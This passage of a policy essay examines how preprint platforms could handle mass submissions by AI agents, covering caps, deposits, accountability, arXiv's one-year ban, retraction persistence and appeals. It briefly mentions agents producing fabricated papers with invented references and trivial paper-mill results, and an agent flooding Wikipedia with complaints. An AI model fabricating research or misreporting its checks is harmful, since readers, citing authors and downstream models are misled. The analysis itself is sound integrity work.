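Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle before sending each email. The puzzle would be moderately hard to solve but very easy to check. Someone who sends a few messages a day would hardly notice, while a spammer with a million messages would need a great deal of computing. Senders would not need a bank card or an identity document.

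Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spam, first from what spam earns and then from the computing power spammers can steal by breaking into other people's machines. The two estimates were similar, and records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles that hard would stop many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

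The objection is at least as strong for papers, because a false paper is worth more than a junk email. In the example above, where the platform catches 60% of false papers, the puzzle would have to cost about $23 to replace the deposit. If renting one processor core costs 5 cents an hour, that is 460 hours of computing. A student with an eight-core laptop would have to run it for more than two days to submit one paper, while the same computing would be a negligible load for a company with a data centre. Small puzzles might still discourage mass voting or commenting, where each action is worth very little.

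Requiring operators to check someone else's work for each entry they file would be more useful than requiring computation that only burns electricity. An operator would have its agent rerun another person's code, and the platform would compare the result with other reruns. People who don't want to do compulsory reviews do them badly, as ICML found, and these checks would have the same weakness. The platform could catch operators who make up their answers by including a few entries with known results.

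### Honest authors with many papers

Avasthi describes a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis, and authors with a conference deadline. All of them may want to submit more than two papers in one month, though none is flooding arXiv. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so an author whose paper is rejected by a moderator's mistake loses half of that month's submissions. Avasthi worries that people will hold back unusual work rather than risk a rejection.

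Unused places could carry over. If a platform let operators save up to six, the lab could post its three papers on the same day, and its yearly total would stay the same. But a forger who opened accounts three months in advance could also save places, and would then need only 166 accounts instead of 496 for 991 uploads. So only operators with a few entries that have passed checks should be able to save places. The platform could also return the place when an author wins an appeal.

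arXiv's limit affects large collaborations less. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects them to get around it by having different co-authors submit. A collaboration of 1,000 people could in principle submit 2,000 papers a month, while someone who works alone can submit two. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and Avasthi notes that a paper mill can follow that advice just as easily.

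Counting each paper against every author would close this gap but do much more harm. A physicist in a collaboration of thousands can be named on more than a hundred papers a year, mostly written by other people. Charging each author only a fraction of a paper would be fairer to large teams, but a paper mill could then add invented names to reduce its share. For agents, the simplest answer is to count every entry against the operator of the agent that filed it, whoever else is named on the paper. Operators could still take turns filing, so a platform should look for groups of operators whose entries share co-authors, text or code.

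### Urgent corrections

A limit does the most harm when it keeps a known error online. If an operator has used both of the month's places and then finds that a published number is wrong, waiting for the next month would leave the error up for as long as four weeks. telescoper wondered whether arXiv's cap covers replacements, and arXiv's moderation policy suggests that it mostly doesn't. The cap applies to new submissions, and authors can replace a paper freely until its fifth version and once a week after that.

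Platforms for agents should follow this example and let operators correct or withdraw their own entries at any time. An operator could abuse this by replacing an old, checked report with an entirely different one, so software should compare the versions and treat a very large change as a new entry.

Rate limits are harder to apply to corrections of other people's work. A researcher who finds a dangerous error in someone else's medical paper may have to publish the correction as a new entry, which counts toward the researcher's limit. An exemption for every entry labelled "urgent" would soon be useless because operators would overuse the label. It would be better to reserve a small amount of moderator time for such cases and give lower priority in future to operators who repeatedly claim urgency without a good reason.

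### Results that are correct but trivial

Avasthi would rather have better checks than a cap. Submissions that link their claims to data, code and records of the work would move quickly, and the rest would wait. If these records let moderators spend five minutes on an entry instead of ten, the same people could check twice as many, so good records are a reason to raise the cap. Avasthi also argues that paper-mill work has no real research behind it, and that machines can detect this.

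That argument doesn't cover an automated mill that produces correct but trivial proofs. The first *n* odd numbers are well known to add up to *n*², so a program could prove that the first 7,413 odd numbers add up to 54,952,569, then do the same for 7,414, and continue indefinitely. A proof checker would accept every one. The references could be real, the run record would be genuine, and every rerun would give the same answer. A real mill would choose something less obvious, such as a slightly better constant in an inequality that few people use.

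Penalties don't work here either, because nothing in the entry is false, so a platform can't fairly keep the deposit. It can only reject the entry, so *pD* drops out of the deterrence condition. With a gain of $60, a production cost of $1, free identities and no fee, the platform would have to reject more than 98% of trivial papers before the mill lost money. With a $20 fee, rejecting 65% would be enough. Fees and caps are therefore more useful against trivial results than against false ones, since they don't depend on proving that anyone did wrong.

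Software can help find these papers. A platform could give an automatic prover the known theorems and a few seconds to derive the new one. If it succeeds, the result probably follows easily from what people already know. Success should only prompt a closer look, because an important observation can also have a very short proof, and as provers improve they will be able to prove a growing number of valuable results in seconds. Someone who knows the field still has to decide whether a result matters, and arXiv's moderators no longer have enough time to do that.

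An operator with 10,000 related results could also file them as one dataset, with the general theorem at the top. The platform would count it as a single entry, and a moderator could check the method and a small sample. Anyone who needs a particular case could still find it, but nobody would gain 10,000 publications.

A similar arrangement could answer Avasthi's best argument, that small, unfinished or negative results are often useful to someone. Storing them takes very little human time, and most of the work is in checking and announcing them. A platform could accept any number of small results in a separate, searchable store, labeled as unchecked, and apply the cap only to entries that it announces or registers with a DOI. It would have to keep citation indexes from counting the references in stored entries, or the store would become the easiest place to plant citations.

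## Who answers for an agent's entry, and can a false one be undone?

Caps and audits reduce the number of false entries, but some will still get through. Somebody then has to answer for each one, and the platform has to stop it from misleading people.

### Three views on admitting agents

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journal editors, opposes listing AI tools as authors. It reasons that a tool can't take responsibility for a paper and, because it isn't a legal entity, can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Human authors are therefore responsible for the whole manuscript, including any part that a tool produced. arXiv takes the same position and holds each author individually responsible for the whole paper.

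Others would publish agents' work in separate venues, such as the Agents4Science conference and the Agentic Journal of Political Science. *Closing the empirical loop* expects such venues to give early signs of how evaluation might work while publishers renegotiate their rules. Readers of these venues know that agents produced the work, but anyone can cite it in an ordinary paper, so separate venues don't keep it out of the rest of the literature.

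The founders of aiXiv would judge work by its quality, whether a person or an agent made it, so that good work by agents can be published.

*Closing the empirical loop* partly supports them. Its researchers built a system that ran three psychology studies on data from 288 participants. They point out that publishers trust human papers more because they assume people have checked them. In practice, supervision varies widely between research groups, and it may sometimes be worse than the checks inside an automated system. But the researchers accept that, for now, an identifiable person must answer for each paper and any corrections, and they want publishers to distinguish real accountability from a nominal signature. Several of them work for the company that owns the system, so they have an interest in defending automated work. However, a stricter test of accountability would also make that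 work harder to publish.

### What a real signature would involve

Each of the three studies took the system about 17 hours and cost $114, not counting payments to participants. Each also produced around 7,700 lines of code and 40 to 50 references. A person can sign for all this in seconds, but checking the references alone would take at least two hours at three minutes each.

Besides signing, the researchers obtained ethics approval, launched the experiment by hand, monitored the data collection, and reran the analyses to confirm the reported numbers. Experts who read the manuscripts still found mistakes. One paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections and made a false claim about a debate in its field. Rerunning the code would not have revealed the false claim, because it was in the text, not the analysis.

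A platform could make signatures more meaningful by asking operators which claims they checked and how. Specific answers are easier to disprove than "I take responsibility for this paper". For example, an investigator can disprove "I opened every reference" by finding one that doesn't exist. An honest operator could answer in a few minutes, and "I didn't check this" should be acceptable, since readers would then know where to be careful.

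### Where the views part

The three views differ mainly on whether a penalty can reach anyone and whether a platform can check quality at the necessary scale.

Banning an agent achieves little when its operator can register another in minutes. Under COPE's approach, a person with a reputation to lose answers for the paper, but only if the name on it is real. Elena Vasquez, the most frequent ghost author on Zenodo, doesn't exist and so can't be sanctioned. A rule that only humans may be authors therefore needs identity checks, or it will mostly restrain people who were already honest.

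Judging work by quality avoids this problem wherever the checks are good enough. A proof checker, for example, gives the same result whoever submits the proof. Checks on most empirical work aren't good enough yet. AI reviewers accepted many fabricated papers in *BadScientist*, and there aren't enough people to read everything closely. Platforms therefore need someone to hold responsible for the mistakes that reviewers miss in empirical work.

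But a person can be responsible for an entry without being its author. If an agent did nearly all the work, a rule that only people can be authors pushes the operator to claim credit for research they barely contributed to. An entry could instead name the agent as its maker and the operator as the person responsible for it. This would keep COPE's safeguard of having a person answer for the work, and would describe more accurately who did it.

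### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich of arXiv announced a penalty for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. They lose access for a year, and afterwards a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that the announcement was a thread on X, not a formal page on arXiv's site.

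According to The Next Web, arXiv imposes the ban only after a moderator finds the evidence and a section chair confirms it, and the author can appeal. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will require peer-reviewed papers from some of them, and it typically lifts this restriction after three papers.

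The high standard of evidence protects honest authors, because moderators don't have to guess whether AI wrote a paper. But a failed lookup isn't incontrovertible evidence that a reference is fake, since the tools also flag many real works. Somebody has to search for the reference by hand before accusing anyone.

The standard also limits the ban to carelessness, so, as The Next Web points out, it won't catch a fluent paper with fabricated data. Even with models from 2025, the system in *Closing the empirical loop* averaged zero invented references, though the average rose to six when the researchers switched off the component that retrieves and stores papers. An agent with a decent reference checker can therefore avoid the clearest trigger for a ban and still submit a paper that is wrong.

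arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be on the paper. If someone adds a name without permission, arXiv would generally refer the matter to that person's institution. For a collaboration of thousands, it would let the collaboration identify the member who posted the paper and impose the main penalty. These exceptions are sensible, but a student who trusted a supervisor's reference list could still lose a year.

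### Can arXiv police it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce its ban for submitting AI content. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Richardson argues that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will reach arXiv each year, and that staff would have to judge each case and handle the appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few cases, the risk of a ban may be too low to change anyone's behaviour.

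As a rough estimate, suppose that 1% of September's 40,363 submissions, or 404 papers, contained provable evidence of unchecked AI output. If each case took half an hour and a quarter of the authors appealed, at two hours per appeal, the work would total about 400 hours a month. The 505 cases and appeals would add only about 6% to the nearly 9,000 support tickets that Boboris reports for that month. Confirming the bans would be harder, because section chairs would have to confirm all 404 and arXiv has far fewer chairs than moderators.

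Selective enforcement could still deter people with a lot to lose. If a researcher values a year's access at $5,000, a 5% risk of losing it is an expected loss of $250, which should justify two hours of checking references. Someone using an invented name would lose almost nothing from a ban, however likely it was.

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin told Times Higher Education that she welcomes the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills, not legitimate authors. But the ban may restrain careless legitimate authors more than it restrains mills. A mill's customers are often real researchers who would suffer from a ban, but the mill can run a reference checker and keep operating.

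### Where a false entry goes next

Once a platform accepts a false entry, indexes may copy it, authors may cite it, and AI tools may repeat it. To test whether AI tools would repeat false information, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. Smithsonian Magazine reports that ChatGPT might then suggest it to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

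This shows that an invented disease can reach users, but not how often it does. Bixonimania was also an easy case in one respect, because there was no real research on it to contradict the false information. A false claim about aspirin would have to compete with thousands of real papers. Platforms should take particular care with entries that introduce a new disease, material or method, because an AI tool may have no other source on it.

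Research on retracted papers gives a better idea of how long false entries stay in use. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison group. Two years after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many, a relative drop of nearly two-thirds. Retraction helps, but each paper still got about two citations in that second year.

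The study also found that 2.1% of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited work that journals had retracted by January 2024. This includes papers that cited the work before its retraction. Only about 0.5% of biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cited work retracted in an earlier year.

*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that retracted papers with many news mentions gained citations after retraction, and suggests that some researchers never saw the retraction notice. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mohasel Arjomandi's result, because a paper can be cited more than before and still be cited less than similar papers.

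*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that 53% of a random sample of 397 retracted papers were cited at least a year after retraction. OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of the 397, so missing data is not the main problem, and most of the citing authors could have found out with a simple lookup. The mean of 5.6 late citations per paper overstates the typical case, since the median was one and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

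### AI tools and retracted work

AI tools are even less likely to notice a retraction when they work from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. Without internet access, the models wrongly answered in 82% to 88% of cases that the article had not been retracted. A test on 34,070 sound articles produced only 28 false claims of retraction.

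One reason may be the training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that 79% of them don't mention the retraction. An AI model did nearly all the reading and classification for this study, so the figures deserve some caution. Developers can remove the papers from the next version of the collection, but that won't change models already trained on it, so a tool has to check whether a paper has been retracted when it answers a question.

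Labels can help a lot if they accompany the text. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models did so 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the test easy, and the passages came from laws, not scientific papers, but the result suggests that the models erred mostly because they lacked information they could have used.

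Nothing obliges an AI company to supply that information to its models. As Queen and Woahn write on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, "markers are descriptions, not instructions." They want publishers, libraries and technology companies to agree on shared rules for how AI tools use research. Woahn has a commercial interest in such rules because he co-founded a company that helps publishers sell content for AI products, but the gap they describe is real.

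### Ways to repair the record

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine before indexing | Copying and citation during the hold | Errors that nobody finds in time |
| Warning label | Unwitting use by anyone who sees the label | Copies without the label |
| Retraction notice | Many new citations | Authors and tools that don't check |
| Withdrawal of all an operator's entries | Further use of that operator's other false entries | Copies on other sites |
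| Notice to downstream users | Continued reliance in known citing papers | Readers who left no citation, and trained models |

Quarantine avoids the most trouble because the platform doesn't have to recall anything. The platform could record the upload date at once, so an honest author doesn't lose credit for being first, and register a DOI only after the checks are finished. Until then it would also have to block search crawlers, since Google Scholar can index an entry without a DOI. For most entries the hold could last minutes, because checks like those that exposed the Zenodo ghosts are nearly instant.

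When a false entry has spread, the platform should publish a notice. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Platforms should therefore decide what to do about the entry separately from what to do about the operator. For example, an agent's honest mistake may require retracting the entry without banning the operator.

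COPE's guidelines recommend retraction for fictitious authorship and for undisclosed use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. They also tell editors not to wait for authors who won't cooperate, which matters for agents whose operators may never reply. If an investigation will take months, editors should publish an expression of concern, which warns readers before a verdict is reached. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland objects that the guidelines set no deadline for publishing a retraction notice, which can take many months after the decision to retract. Grey wants it published within a few weeks.

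Few platforms follow up with people who have cited a false entry, though doing so is fairly easy. Guillaume Cabanac built a program that finds papers citing retracted work and has posted comments on more than 1,700 of them. A platform could automatically notify each citing author and ask whether their conclusion depends on the retracted result. An agent that used the result in a calculation could often redo the calculation without it within hours.

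The notice shouldn't imply that the citing paper is also false. Papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted themselves, but of the 218,561 such papers in Mohasel Arjomandi's study, journals had retracted only 683 (0.3%) by October 2026.

### Withdrawing everything by one author

If one of an operator's entries turns out to be fraudulent, a platform may want to withdraw the rest, but this can go wrong. *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes a recent example involving an author named Edward Mason, who had no earlier record in research integrity that Bik could find. His profile on the preprint server SSRN listed 36 papers, 31 of them dated between 19 and 29 August 2026. Many of the papers criticised people who investigate scientific papers, and ten mentioned Bik.

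Bik complained to SSRN on 4 October, questioning the quality of the arguments, Mason's identity and his use of AI. By 23 November SSRN had marked all 36 papers as withdrawn. Each carries the same notice, which refers to "information brought to SSRN's attention" but doesn't identify the problem. Mason says his name is real, and he contests the withdrawal. His ResearchGate profile still listed 143 items on 2 December.

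Bik is a party to this dispute, and she doesn't know whether her complaint led to the withdrawals. Nobody has shown that an agent wrote or filed the papers. SSRN may have had good reasons for withdrawing them, but readers can't tell whether it objected to the author's identity, the use of AI or specific false claims. COPE asks for more in batch retractions, where each notice should explain that the article belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation, and editors should offer authors who weren't involved a fresh review before the notices appear.

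A platform could put a warning label on all of the operator's entries and then check them. Checking a sample wouldn't be enough to clear the rest. Suppose an operator has 39 other entries and the platform checks ten at random. If ten of the 39 are false, the chance of missing them all is only about 3%, but if two are false, it is about 55%. The label should therefore stay on each entry until someone has checked it, and the platform should withdraw only entries with a known problem. A flood like the Zenodo ghosts is an exception, and all of its records can be withdrawn, because the same fake journals and false dates are evidence against every one.

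### Permanent identifiers and records

A DOI is supposed to keep working, and an append-only log never loses an entry. Both help investigators trace a forgery, but they also preserve the false entry. Deleting it isn't a good fix, because people who relied on it could no longer see what it claimed, and Google Scholar might still count its citations.

It is better to mark a false entry as retracted than to delete it. Its DOI can lead to a page with the retraction notice, the reason, the dates and a clearly marked copy of the original. The entry's reference list should stay in the metadata with the same mark, so that indexes can subtract those citations.

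A withdrawn paper should also keep its original posting date. All 36 of Mason's papers now show 10 November as their posting date, although they were online well before that. Bik suspects that SSRN withdrew them on 10 November. If so, the withdrawal overwrote the evidence of when people could have read them. On Zenodo, registration dates that nobody could edit exposed the backdating.

Platforms do have to delete some material, such as a patient's private data or a libellous accusation. An append-only log can allow this if it stores only a hash of each file and the platform keeps the file elsewhere. The platform can then delete the file, and the hash will still show that an entry existed without revealing its contents.

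### Appeals

Even a strict standard of evidence will produce some wrongful bans. If arXiv banned everyone who signed any of 404 papers a month, and was wrong about 1% of the papers, it would wrongly ban the signers of about 48 papers a year. In its moderation generally, arXiv treats the result of an appeal as final and gives no feedback with it. This saves volunteers' time, but an author who loses may never learn what was wrong.

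An accusation should identify the exact evidence. If the evidence is a reference that appears to be invented, the author can answer by supplying the cited work, and the appeal may take only minutes. Someone who wasn't involved in the first decision should hear the appeal.

Agents can also write appeals, as TomWikiAssist did when it complained about Wikipedia's editors, so appeals could flood a platform too. The platform could allow one appeal per decision and require the operator to file it under a verified identity. During the appeal, the operator could correct existing entries but not add new ones. A deadline of perhaps 30 days would keep a slow platform from prolonging a disputed ban. If the platform missed it, the ban would lapse but the warning label would stay.

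When an appeal succeeds, the platform should add the reversal to the log and send it to every index and citing author that received the original notice. Otherwise, other databases may keep showing a sound paper as retracted.
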